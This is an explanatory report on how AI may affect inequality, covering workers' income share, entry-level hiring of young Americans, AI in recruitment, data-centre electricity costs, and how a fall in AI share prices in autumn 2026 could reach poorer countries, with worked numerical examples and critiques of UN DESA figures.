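Even if a country gains from AI, many of its people may not. UN DESA worries that owners of capital will gain more than workers, that some people will lose jobs or struggle to find a first one, and that data centres will push up electricity bills. The best evidence is that young Americans' employment has fallen since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, although AI is probably not the only reason. There is little sign yet that AI has changed how income is divided between workers and owners. Data centres seem to affect electricity bills mainly where there are many of them.

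### Workers and owners

Automation can raise output while reducing workers' share of it. Suppose a company with ten workers adds $1 million of value a year. It pays each worker $60,000, and the other $400,000 goes to its owners. The company then installs an AI system that lets seven workers produce 10% more than ten did, and raises their pay by 10%. The table shows what happens if the other three workers find no work, and if each instead finds a job elsewhere that pays $50,000 and adds $80,000 of value.

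| | Before | After, if the three find no work | After, if they find new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,340,000 |
| Paid to workers | $600,000 | $462,000 | $612,000 |
| Left for owners | $400,000 | $638,000 | $728,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 42% | 46% |

In the last column, workers as a group earn slightly more than before, but their share of income has fallen by 14 percentage points. The three who had to move each took a pay cut of $10,000.

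How much this widens inequality depends on who the owners are. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold, so most of any extra profit would go to people who are already well off. The effect would be smaller in a country where public pension funds own much of the capital. If rival companies install the same AI system, competition will force them all to cut their prices, and customers will get part of what the owners would have kept.

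Besides Acemoglu's warning about the labour share, UN DESA also cites his argument that AI threatens well-paid work such as programming, whereas earlier automation affected a narrower range of jobs. If AI holds down programmers' pay and reduces labour's share of income, the gap between programmers and cleaners could narrow while both groups fall further behind shareholders.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity give a rough idea of how far labour's share of income could fall. If AI adds 1.5% to output over a decade, as Arnon expects, and owners take all of the gain, a labour share of 60% falls to 59.1%. If AI adds 30% and owners again take it all, the share falls to 46%. It could fall further if owners also gain income that workers earn now, as in the middle column of the table.

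The main counterargument is that AI helps less skilled workers most. In customer support, for example, an AI assistant can suggest to a new agent what an experienced one would say. Suppose a new agent solves four problems an hour and an experienced one solves six, and AI raises these figures to 5.5 and 6.2. The experienced agent's lead shrinks from 50% to 13%, and the difference in their pay may shrink too.

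But trials like this study people who already have the job. An employer whose new agents become almost 40% more productive may hire fewer of them. AI could therefore narrow pay gaps within an occupation while making it harder to enter.

Data on the labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers, do not settle whether AI is widening inequality. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reported on a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The headline lists AI as a cause, but the timing does not fit generative AI well. An ILO official told journalists that labour income had stagnated over the previous two years, so workers' share had not recovered as inflation came down. The share therefore seems to have been flat rather than falling during roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

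The labour share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. When oil prices jump, as they did in 2026, oil companies' profits rise much faster than their workers' wages, which lowers the labour share in major oil-producing countries. A fall in the labour share in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect unless it was largest in the industries that use AI most.

### Have young workers lost jobs because of AI?

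The January report cites a 6% fall in employment among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations. The figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which is based on monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

The study covers full-time employees with a recorded job title at firms that used ADP's service in every month from January 2021 to July 2025. The sample has between 3.5 million and 5 million workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22–25. UN DESA describes the analysis as covering 25 million workers, but that is roughly the number of people whose employers use ADP.

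Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Software developers and customer service representatives ranked high, and nursing aides ranked low. In the most exposed occupations, employment of older workers rose by 6–9% after late 2022, while employment of young workers fell, by nearly 20% among software developers aged 22–25.

Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to those in less exposed ones, after accounting for how well their firms were doing. The estimate compares workers at the same firm in the same month, so a general hiring freeze would affect both groups.

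The gap has since widened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) extends the data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22–25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025.

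The 19% figure mostly reflects firms hiring fewer young people, not 19% of these workers losing their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. Total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The shortfall is large for young people but small for the whole workforce. About 57% of workers aged 22–25 were in the exposed occupations in late 2022, so a 21-percentage-point difference in growth equals about 12% of that age group's jobs. Because the group is less than a tenth of the sample, the shortfall is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

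Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to compare occupations. Young workers did worst in occupations where people mostly used AI to do whole tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people mainly used AI to help with their own work.

One suggested explanation is that AI is good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things nobody has written down, such as which customers need a phone call rather than an email. AI can therefore make a new employee more productive and still reduce the number of new employees a firm needs.

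### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and their checks show why. The table compares job growth between November 2022 and June 2026 for workers aged 22–25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Each row after the first allows for another possible cause of the difference. The two columns use different sets of firms, selected by how long each firm had been in the data.

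| What the comparison allows for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Allowing for interest rates barely changes the result, even though companies tend to cut hiring when borrowing becomes expensive and US rates rose sharply in 2022–2023. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) likewise concluded that rates do not explain the fall in entry-level hiring well.

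Education makes much more difference. When the comparison allows for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, the gap shrinks by half or more, and the estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to rule out zero with the usual 95% confidence. Perhaps graduates have had a hard time for other reasons, such as overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. But if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at university, it would hurt graduates most, and allowing for education would hide part of its effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that a weak market for graduates does not fully explain the gap.

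The timing is also less clear than it first seemed. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models were widely used. Their revised paper finds that employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged in some earlier periods, particularly during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection too. But in the payroll data, exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

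*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), reviewing the debate, notes that young workers may also suffer most from any hiring slowdown. When firms stop hiring, an experienced accountant can keep her job, but a new graduate can't get one. Hiring did slow in the United States, where the average job search lengthened from under 20 weeks in early 2023 to more than 24 in September 2025, according to UN DESA. But a general slowdown should also have hurt young people in less exposed occupations, and their employment grew. A slowdown could still hurt young people in exposed occupations more, because they more often start work after university, at 22 or later, and so depend more on new hiring at that age.

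Other data show smaller effects, or none. Chandar, one of the three researchers, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the US government's monthly household survey. But that survey covers only about 44,000–51,000 employed people of all ages, so it includes too few 22-year-old programmers to reveal much about them. The payroll data are also limited, because they include few very small firms and only firms that survived the whole period. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and that the results of comparisons within firms now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

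Research from other countries is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no clear link between AI and overall employment, and a British one that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions. Freelancers felt the effects early. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. But demand for freelancers who could program machine-learning systems rose by 24%.

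AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in the United States, but by less than 19%. Causes other than AI do not easily explain why young workers did worst in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks, or why experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. But the checks for education suggest that other causes could account for at least half of the gap.

### Can growing firms make up for lost jobs?

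UN DESA also cites a more reassuring study by Hampole and others (2025). They used job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles to follow American firms until 2023, and found that demand for workers in exposed occupations fell. But firms that became more productive by using AI grew and hired more people, which offset the losses.

Suppose a bank has 50 clerks and 50 other employees, and AI lets it do the same work with 45 clerks. If the bank then grows by about 5%, it will employ 100 people again, but only about 47 of them will be clerks. The three clerks whose jobs are gone may not be able to do the new jobs that replaced them. So even when a study finds no effect on total employment, some workers may have suffered serious losses.

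This study is a weak guide to 2026. Its data end about a year after ChatGPT's release, so most of the AI in it was older software for tasks such as prediction. Firms that use AI can also grow by taking customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. In that case, their growth would overstate the number of new jobs in the economy as a whole.

In business surveys cited by UN DESA, most of the job cuts that firms attributed to generative AI were in customer support and administrative processing. Companies had often outsourced this work already, so some of the losses may fall on contractors and workers abroad. The January report also cites a World Economic Forum projection that between 2025 and 2030, employment could fall by about 20% in jobs such as bank teller and data entry clerk and double in fields such as big data analytics. Bank tellers who lose their jobs are unlikely to become data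 analysts without a lot of help.

By May 2026, UN DESA considered slower entry-level hiring and widening skills gaps more immediate risks than outright job losses. The American payroll data support this view, because hiring has fallen but young workers are not leaving their jobs at a higher rate.

UN DESA's other figure, a global youth unemployment rate of 12.4% in 2025, is weak evidence of AI's effects. The rate was about 13% in 2023, so it has fallen slightly since AI came into wide use. Most of the world's young people live in poorer countries, where the usual problem is a shortage of formal jobs of any kind.

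Slower hiring of young people most clearly widens inequality between generations, since experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs. It does not necessarily make a country's incomes less equal overall, because many of the affected jobs, such as software development, pay well, and the graduates who miss out on them often come from comfortable families. UN DESA warns that long periods out of work early in life can harm people's later careers. Firms may also lack experienced staff in ten years if they hire fewer junior employees now.

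Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and company shares. So far, then, the difference is mostly between people who get these jobs and people who don't, and much of it will not appear in statistics on workers' wages.

### AI in hiring

AI also influences who gets the jobs that remain. UN DESA cites a survey in which 90% of human resources chiefs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, said they used AI tools. It warns that language models can favour some social groups over others because of biased training data or developers' choices when adjusting a model.

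Bjørg Sandkjær, a UN assistant secretary-general, told reporters in October 2026 that AI used in hiring often reproduces existing biases, with severe implications for women's employment, according to Inter Press Service's *Prioritize Social Inclusion as Rapid Transformations Risk Leaving Millions Behind* (2026).

Human recruiters are biased too, so AI makes hiring less fair only if it is more biased than the people it replaces. AI can also be easier to test, because a company can give it thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and correct any bias it finds.

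The greater danger is that many employers will use the same tool. Suppose five employers each have a 20% chance of unfairly rejecting a particular applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same AI tool and it gives all five the same result, the chance is 1 in 5.

Job applicants' use of AI may also help people with good connections. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) reports that employers find AI-written applications hard to tell apart and are returning to personal referrals. A graduate whose parents know people in the industry will get a referral more easily.

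### Who pays for data centres' electricity?

UN DESA's January report describes electricity as a hidden cost of AI. It cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use close to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. Data centres account for roughly 10% of the expected growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and the rest comes from other uses, such as industry, air conditioning and electric cars. But data centres cluster in a few places, where their share of the growth can be far higher.

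When demand for electricity grows faster than supply, prices rise because grid operators have to run more expensive power stations. Higher demand can also require new lines and substations. Regulators usually divide the cost of new transmission lines among all customers, on the grounds that a stronger grid benefits everyone.

Suppose a utility builds a power line for a group of data centres at a cost of $60 million a year. If the data centres use 40% of the utility's electricity and pay 40% of the cost, the other customers pay the remaining $36 million for a line they may not have needed. With 1.2 million other customers, that comes to $30 each per year. If the data centres close or never open, the other customers could have to pay the full $60 million.

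New demand can also lower bills, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents each. Data centres then add 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If serving them costs an extra $100 million a year, the average cost falls to 9.2 cents. If it costs an extra $400 million, the average rises to 11.7 cents. The effect on other customers therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and whether data centres pay the costs they add.

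Until recently, American experience was closer to the cheaper case. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices. This pattern may not last, because the first data centres could use spare capacity that will not be available to later ones.

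The electricity price increases that UN DESA cites for 2025–2030, including 8.6% in the United States, come from Bogmans and others (2025). The US figure assumes that renewable power and transmission lines expand slowly, so it is more a warning than a central forecast. UN DESA says actual prices will depend on how quickly supply grows.

An 8.6% increase would burden poorer households most, because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity. A family that earns $20,000 a year and pays $150 a month for electricity would pay $155 more a year, or almost 0.8% of its income. A family that earns $200,000 and pays $250 a month would pay $258 more, or about 0.13% of its income, which is about a sixth of the poorer family's share.

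UN DESA reports that in parts of the United States with many data centres, wholesale electricity prices in 2025 were "up to 257 per cent higher" than in 2020. This figure is easy to misread because it describes the most extreme location, not the average. Starting from 2020 also exaggerates the increase, because the pandemic had cut demand that year and natural gas was unusually cheap. The increase also reflects every cause of higher prices, including more expensive gas and general inflation, not only data centres.

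Wholesale prices are also only part of a household's bill, which also covers local lines and customer service. If the wholesale price was 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, a 257% increase would add 5.1 cents. For a household that paid 13 cents in total, about the American average that year, the bill would rise by roughly 40% if nothing else changed. That would be a serious increase for a poor family, but far less than 257%.

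UN DESA gives two examples of higher electricity bills, Dublin and Virginia. In Dublin, data centres account for about 80% of local electricity demand. Irish electricity suppliers raised prices by more than 10% in October 2025, citing the need to invest in the grid. Data centres are one reason for this investment, but Ireland also needs a stronger grid to connect wind farms and heat more homes with electricity, so the price rise does not show how much data centres add to household bills.

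UN DESA reports a planned 15% increase in Virginia's base electricity rates over 2026 and 2027 to pay for expanding the grid. Base rates are one part of a bill, alongside fuel and other charges. If they make up half of it, the whole bill rises by about 7.5%. UN DESA also writes that Virginia has nearly a third of the world's data centres, which looks much too high. The state legislature's audit commission put Northern Virginia, which has most of the state's data centres, at 13% of global capacity in 2024.

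Electricity bills in 2026 will also be an unreliable measure of AI's effect. The war in the Middle East has raised the price of natural gas, which many countries burn to make electricity, so bills in much of Europe and Asia would have risen even without new data centres. Comparing neighbouring areas with and without data centres would isolate AI's effect better than using a national average.

Higher electricity prices could also lead to job losses. UN DESA notes that factories that use a lot of power tend to move when electricity becomes too expensive, and that data centres employ few people once construction ends. A town could, for example, lose a metal works with 500 employees and gain a data centre with 50. The data centre might still be worth having if it pays enough local tax to fund schools or lower other taxes.

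UN DESA estimates that generating electricity for data centres will add about 1.7 gigatons of greenhouse gases between 2025 and 2030, which it compares to 4.5% of the world's emissions in 2025. Because the data-centre total covers several years, the average is less than 1% of world emissions a year.

### The UN's October 2026 report

UN DESA's *World Social Report 2026*, published on 15 October 2026, also warns about AI and inequality. A different team in the same division of the department led the work. The report is about who takes part in economic, digital and energy transitions, so it deals much more with inequality within countries than the January report does.

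*AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (UN News, 2026) extends the warning to groups that the January report hardly discusses in connection with AI. It lists older people, people with disabilities, migrants, Indigenous Peoples and low-income communities among those at risk, because benefiting from new technology often requires specialised skills and access to the latest equipment.

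Unequal access to AI matters most in poorer countries, where few people have the kind of office job that AI threatens. Inter Press Service reports that the UN team thinks AI could raise farm output and rural incomes, but expects communities without affordable internet access or digital skills to fall further behind. If one village can get AI advice on pests and the next has no mobile signal, the first may harvest more and push down the price that both receive, leaving the second poorer than before even if nobody there loses a job to AI.

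Income inequality rose in more than 50 countries between 2000 and 2024, including 23 high-income ones, according to Xinhua's *UN report urges social inclusion amid rapid global transformation* (2026). Generative AI was in wide use for only the last two of those years, so it can explain very little of the increase. In 2025, 58% of the world's workers had informal jobs, typically without a contract or social insurance, so they would have little protection if AI reduced demand for their work.

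The UN team also built a dashboard that compares countries' economic, digital and energy transitions with how widely people share in the benefits. Malta, Ireland, the United States, Singapore and China lead on transition, but none is among the top five for inclusion, which are mostly European. Rashmi Banga, who led the team, said this shows that transitions do not automatically include everyone.

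The ranking supports that modest claim but does not show that technology makes countries less equal. The data cover 168 countries, so a country could rank sixth on both lists and still be among the world's best at combining the two. A better test would be whether inclusion worsened in the countries that adopted AI fastest.

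## What would a fall in AI share prices do to poorer countries?

A fall in AI share prices would probably do the most damage in the Asian economies that sell AI hardware. It would seriously hurt poorer countries only if it also caused an American recession or made investors reluctant to lend, as UN DESA fears. When AI shares fell in autumn 2026, foreign investors sold large amounts of Taiwanese and Korean shares but few emerging-market bonds, and they bought record amounts of Indian shares.

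### What worries the UN

Technology shares drove much of the rise in stock markets in 2025. According to UN DESA, emerging-market technology shares rose by more than 50% in the first ten months, emerging-market shares overall by more than 30%, and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, by about 15%. Investors expected data centres to earn large returns, but UN DESA considers those returns uncertain.

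UN DESA judges US share prices by the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings (CAPE) ratio, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years so that one unusual year doesn't distort the result. If a share costs $200 and the company has earned an average of $5 a share, the ratio is 40. The S&P 500's ratio was about 40 in late 2025, compared with an average of 27.7 for 2000–2025. It had been higher only around the peak of the dot-com bubble. If earnings stayed the same, prices would have to fall by about 31% to bring the ratio back to its average.

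UN DESA is also concerned about non-bank lenders, such as private credit funds, which face lighter regulation. In the United States, non-bank institutions hold nearly 75% of the financial sector's assets. Many of them borrow from banks, and these loans make up about 9% of bank lending in both Europe and the United States. For example, a fund might borrow $50 million from a bank, add $50 million from its investors and lend the full $100 million to a data-centre company. If the company can repay only $40 million, the fund's investors lose everything and the bank loses $10 million. The bank may then lend less to other borrowers.

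### Are AI shares overpriced?

A high CAPE ratio is a poor guide to when prices will fall. The ratio rose above 27.7 at the end of 2016, and the S&P 500 had roughly tripled by late 2025.

The ratio also makes fast-growing companies look expensive. Suppose a company's annual earnings rise steadily from $1 to $10 a share over ten years, averaging $5.50. A share price of $165 gives a CAPE ratio of 30, but is only 16.5 times the latest year's earnings. The largest technology companies' profits have grown quickly and pay for much of their data-centre construction, whereas many dot-com companies had no profits.

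Shares in emerging markets look cheap by one measure. In November 2026 they cost about 8 times the earnings analysts expected over the next year, less than half the ratio for the S&P 500, according to 财联社's *AI交易遭遇抛售潮后，全球资金盯上新兴市场低估值资产* (2026). One reason is that analysts had sharply raised their earnings forecasts for the AI companies in the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, the most widely used measure of these markets. Three chip makers, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for nearly 30% of the index.

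But those forecasts assume that AI companies will keep buying chips at high prices. If a chip maker's shares cost $80 and analysts expect earnings of $10 per share, the price-to-earnings ratio is 8. If data-centre construction slows and earnings drop to $2 per share, the ratio rises to 40 at the same share price.

Technology companies may also be overstating their profits. If a company spends $90 billion on chips and expects them to last six years, it counts $15 billion a year as a cost. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the true cost is $30 billion a year. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) analyzes this risk for the largest cloud companies.

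The profits are real, but many depend on other companies' spending on AI, which could fall quickly. Shares could therefore crash even if AI proves as useful as investors hope. The internet transformed the economy, but the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, still lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002.

### How a crash would reach poorer countries

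American households own a lot of shares and would spend less after a crash. If they lost $10 trillion and cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or about 1% of US GDP. If a tenth of that would have gone on imports, other countries would sell about $30 billion less a year to the United States.

Cuts in data-centre spending could cost exporters far more. Furman estimates this spending at $840 billion a year. If companies cut it by a quarter, and 75% of the cut fell on imports, other countries would lose nearly $160 billion of sales, about five times the loss from households' caution. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the loss, but so would Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam.

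A fall in AI share prices could hurt even countries that sell no AI hardware, because investors sell other assets too. A fund that has lost money on American AI shares may sell Kenyan bonds to repay its investors or reduce its risk, even if nothing has changed in Kenya. The IMF found that foreign funds and other foreign non-bank investors in emerging markets are more sensitive to global risk than their local counterparts.

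Foreign investors who sell local bonds usually exchange the proceeds for dollars, which pushes the local currency down. If a currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the government needs 25% more of it to repay the same dollar debt. Imported fuel and food also become more expensive. The central bank may then raise interest rates to contain inflation, even though the economy is already weak.

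Borrowing abroad becomes more expensive as well, because lenders want a higher return for taking a risk. If a government has to replace a $1 billion bond at 10% interest instead of 7%, it pays an extra $30 million a year. It can raise taxes or borrow at home, but cutting spending is often quicker, so an American share-price crash could delay a new hospital in a country that has no AI industry.

UN DESA cites an IMF estimate that a surge in US financial volatility could make emerging-market bond yields about 30% more volatile within four months. A government bond yield that normally moves by 0.10 percentage points a day would then move by 0.13 points. Lenders usually charge more when yields are less predictable, but that does not mean borrowing costs would rise by 30%.

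The dollar often rises in a crisis, but it might not if the crisis began with American shares. In the first ten months of 2025, when investors worried about US growth and public finances, it fell by about 5% against emerging-market currencies. A falling dollar makes dollar debts easier to repay. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, as it did after the dot-com crash, although it would be less free to do so while inflation remains a concern.

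In January 2026, IMF economists estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter financial conditions, would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points that year. In its mid-year update, UN DESA expected the same loss in 2026 if the oil price temporarily rose above $150 a barrel. The oil shock would be worse for most of the poorest countries because they import their fuel. A share-price crash that weakened the world economy would probably make oil cheaper. A crash on the scale of 2000–2002 could do much more harm than the moderate fall in the IMF's estimate.

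### What happened in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Investors doubted that AI spending would pay off and worried that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would delay data-centre construction.

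Asian hardware makers were hit harder. Taiwanese shares fell 16% in one week in November, their worst week since 1991, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). By 20 November the MSCI Emerging Markets Index was more than 20% below its June peak, according to 东方财富网's *AI可持续性担忧引发全球抛售 新兴市场股指料回吐年内全部涨幅* (2026).

That index is a poor guide to developing countries because so much of it consists of Taiwanese and Korean chip makers. On 6 November, when the index briefly reached a seven-month low, about 30% of its companies rose, twice the share of S&P 500 companies that had risen the day before.

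Capital flows are a better test of whether investors were abandoning poorer countries. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of banks and investors, tracks foreigners' purchases and sales of shares and bonds in emerging markets, which it defines to include South Korea and Taiwan. The table combines IIF figures from UN DESA, 信報's *上月新興市場股票淨流出461億美元*, Reuters' *Hawkish Fed triggers emerging market outflows in September* (2026) and EconoTimes' *October Equity Outflows From Emerging Markets Reached $31.7 Billion* (2026).

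| 2026, billions of dollars | Shares | Bonds | Total | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Outflow | Outflow | −70.3 | War in the Middle East |
| June | −46.1 | +28.3 | −17.8 | Sales of Korean and Taiwanese shares |
| September | −19.2 | −7.0 | −26.3 | US interest rates; sales of Korean shares |
| October | −31.7 | −2.1 | −33.8 | Doubts about AI |

UN DESA gives the March figure as $70.3 billion with no minus sign, as if money had flowed in. This must be a misprint, because UN DESA also describes outflows from both shares and bonds and calls March the weakest month since the start of the pandemic. The IIF later called October's withdrawals the largest since March, according to the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026), which also fits an outflow in March.

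Almost 94% of October's outflow came from shares, and the total was less than half of March's. This matters because poorer countries' governments borrow by selling bonds, and few of these countries have large stock markets. In March, foreigners sold bonds as well, just as the war was making fuel more expensive. The war was therefore a much worse shock for most poorer countries than the fall in AI shares.

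A few markets can have a large effect on the total. In June, foreigners withdrew $30.5 billion from Korean shares, $18.3 billion from Taiwanese shares and $14.0 billion from Chinese shares. The net withdrawal across all emerging markets was $46.1 billion, so the others must have received about $17 billion. The IIF's chief economist, Jonathan Fortun, wrote that investors were still willing to lend to emerging markets but less willing to buy more of their shares.

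Investors can also sell shares without having lost confidence. 财联社's *新兴市场，9月遭遇外资“大撤离* (2026) reported that Korean shares had risen 62% in 2026 when foreigners sold heavily in September. An investor whose $100 of Korean shares had grown to $162 could sell $40 of them and still have $122 in Korea, more than in January. Over the first nine months of the year, foreigners withdrew $113.9 billion from emerging-market shares but put $246 billion into bonds.

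Some October figures even suggest large inflows. Funds that buy emerging-market shares received $33.5 billion in one week, the most in two years, according to Коммерсантъ's *Объем инвестиций в фонды развивающихся стран достиг рекорда за два года* (2026), which used Bank of America data. This does not necessarily contradict the IIF, which counts only foreign investors. Fund figures can also include local investors, such as Chinese savers buying funds of Chinese shares.

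Emerging-market bonds in local currencies returned 0.7% between the start of October and about 1 December, while global shares fell 5.3%, according to 황 (2026), in *[ETF 특징주] 신흥국 채권 '뜻밖의 안전자산' EMB 3Q 최대 유입*. Investors looking for safety put money into emerging-market bond funds, the opposite of what UN DESA feared.

India benefited most visibly. Its shares had lagged for months because it has few large AI companies, and in October the rupee was close to a record low. In November foreigners bought more than $12 billion of Indian shares, on course for a monthly record, and the rupee rose more than any other Asian currency, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易退潮下全球资金回流印度 11月流入超120亿美元创纪录* (2026). The MSCI India index was up 11% that month while the emerging-market index was down 10%. Foreigners had still sold more Indian shares than they bought in 2026 as a whole, so part of the November buying was money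 returning after a bad year.

### How much of this was due to AI?

AI was probably the main reason foreigners sold Taiwanese and Korean shares in October. Foreigners withdrew $49.8 billion from seven Asian stock markets that month, with the largest outflows from these two, amid doubts about returns on AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan, South Korea Lead October’s $49.77 Billion Asian Equity Outflow* (2026). That is more than the IIF's total for all emerging markets, so other regions may have received money, or the two sources may count differently.

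September is harder to interpret because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, which pushed up the dollar and made American bonds more attractive. Emerging-market governments and companies that borrow in dollars then had to pay a larger premium over US government bonds. Reuters reported that the IIF linked the pressure on emerging-market bonds to the week of the Fed's decision.

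South Korea's central bank blamed September's outflow of foreign investors' money on rising global long-term interest rates and fears of slower AI investment, according to *외국인 투자자금 8개월째 이탈⋯주식 한 달 만에 순유출 전환* (홍, 2026). The price of insuring Korean government debt against default stayed at 0.22% a year, or $22,000 for $10 million of bonds, so investors were selling Korean shares without becoming more worried that the government would fail to repay.

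Several countries also had problems of their own. 财联社 lists a scandal over fund manipulation in Turkey, the threat that MSCI would remove Indonesia from its main indices, and a plunge in Brazilian shares after President Lula's unexpected re-election. India's gains were not all due to the fall in AI shares, because falling oil prices and rising company profits also attracted investors.

Interest rates and oil prices remain larger risks than AI shares for many emerging markets. Herrera writes in *Mercados emergentes* that it is crucial for these markets that the yield on ten-year US government bonds stays below 5.3% and that oil prices do not surge. American interest rates affect every government that borrows in dollars, whether or not its country's companies make anything for AI.

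### Would the poorest countries escape?

Taken together, UN DESA's warnings imply that a crash could hurt even countries with little share in the AI boom. In autumn 2026, however, Taiwan and South Korea, which had gained most from selling hardware, had the largest outflows, while India attracted money because it had largely missed the boom.

But share prices fell only moderately in those weeks. A crash that caused an American recession could hurt countries that have almost no part in the AI industry. In El Salvador, for example, money that migrants send home from the United States equals 23.1% of GDP. If a recession cut these remittances by 10%, families would lose income worth 2.3% of GDP. Honduras and Guatemala are similarly exposed. However, remittances have held up well in past crises, because migrants often keep supporting their families when their own incomes fall.

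Countries that depend on foreign lenders are also vulnerable. Angola, one of the least developed countries, sold dollar bonds in October 2025 at yields of 9.25% and 10.125%. If lenders became more cautious, Angola might have to pay even more or be unable to borrow. A crash in AI shares could be serious for such a country even if foreign investors own almost none of its companies.

Most of the least developed countries have weaker links to financial markets. Foreigners own few of their shares and bonds, so they have little to sell in a panic. The United States buys only about 10% of these countries' exports, so if American purchases fell by a tenth, they would lose about 1% of their export income. They also have some record of withstanding financial crises that begin elsewhere. In 2009, when the world economy shrank, their combined output kept growing, though more slowly than before.

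Falling metal prices could do more damage. Reinhardt (2026) reported in *Schwellenländerbörsen unter Verkaufsdruck* that prices of industrial and precious metals were still falling in mid-November. A 10% drop in the price of copper from $10,000 a tonne would cost the Democratic Republic of the Congo's mines about $3.3 billion a year, or $30 per resident, at their 2024 output. AI uses too little copper to cause such a drop by itself, but a recession in rich countries could, because builders and carmakers would buy less copper.

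A recession could also reduce aid, because rich countries' governments would collect less tax. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, according to UN DESA, even without a crash. A health ministry that relies on donors for medicines could therefore run short of them even if its country has no stock market.

A crash would have some benefits for poorer countries. If AI companies bought fewer memory chips, phones would become cheaper again. Owners of half-empty data centres might rent out computing power at low prices, just as telecoms companies had to sell undersea cable capacity cheaply after the dot-com crash. Those cables helped India's software and call-centre companies serve customers abroad. A university in Ghana could similarly benefit from computing power that American investors had paid for.

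## What does the UN propose, and what has been done?

UN DESA advises governments to invest in skills, social protection and digital infrastructure, keep markets competitive, protect data and computer systems, and cooperate so that AI narrows the gaps between countries. Most of this advice is sensible, but many of the countries that most need these measures cannot afford them. In 2026 a new UN scientific panel published its first report on AI, and governments met for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. A fund to help developing countries was still a proposal in July.

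### The January report's advice

UN DESA names areas for action but does not give costs or deadlines, or say which organisation should be responsible. Nobody could therefore check in 2030 whether governments had followed the advice. The evidence for this advice also varies a lot between areas.

Of the proposals, digital infrastructure has the best evidence behind it. A quarter of the world's people are offline, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found that when undersea cables brought faster internet to 12 African countries, employment rose in the places that got it, including among less educated workers. They found little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere.

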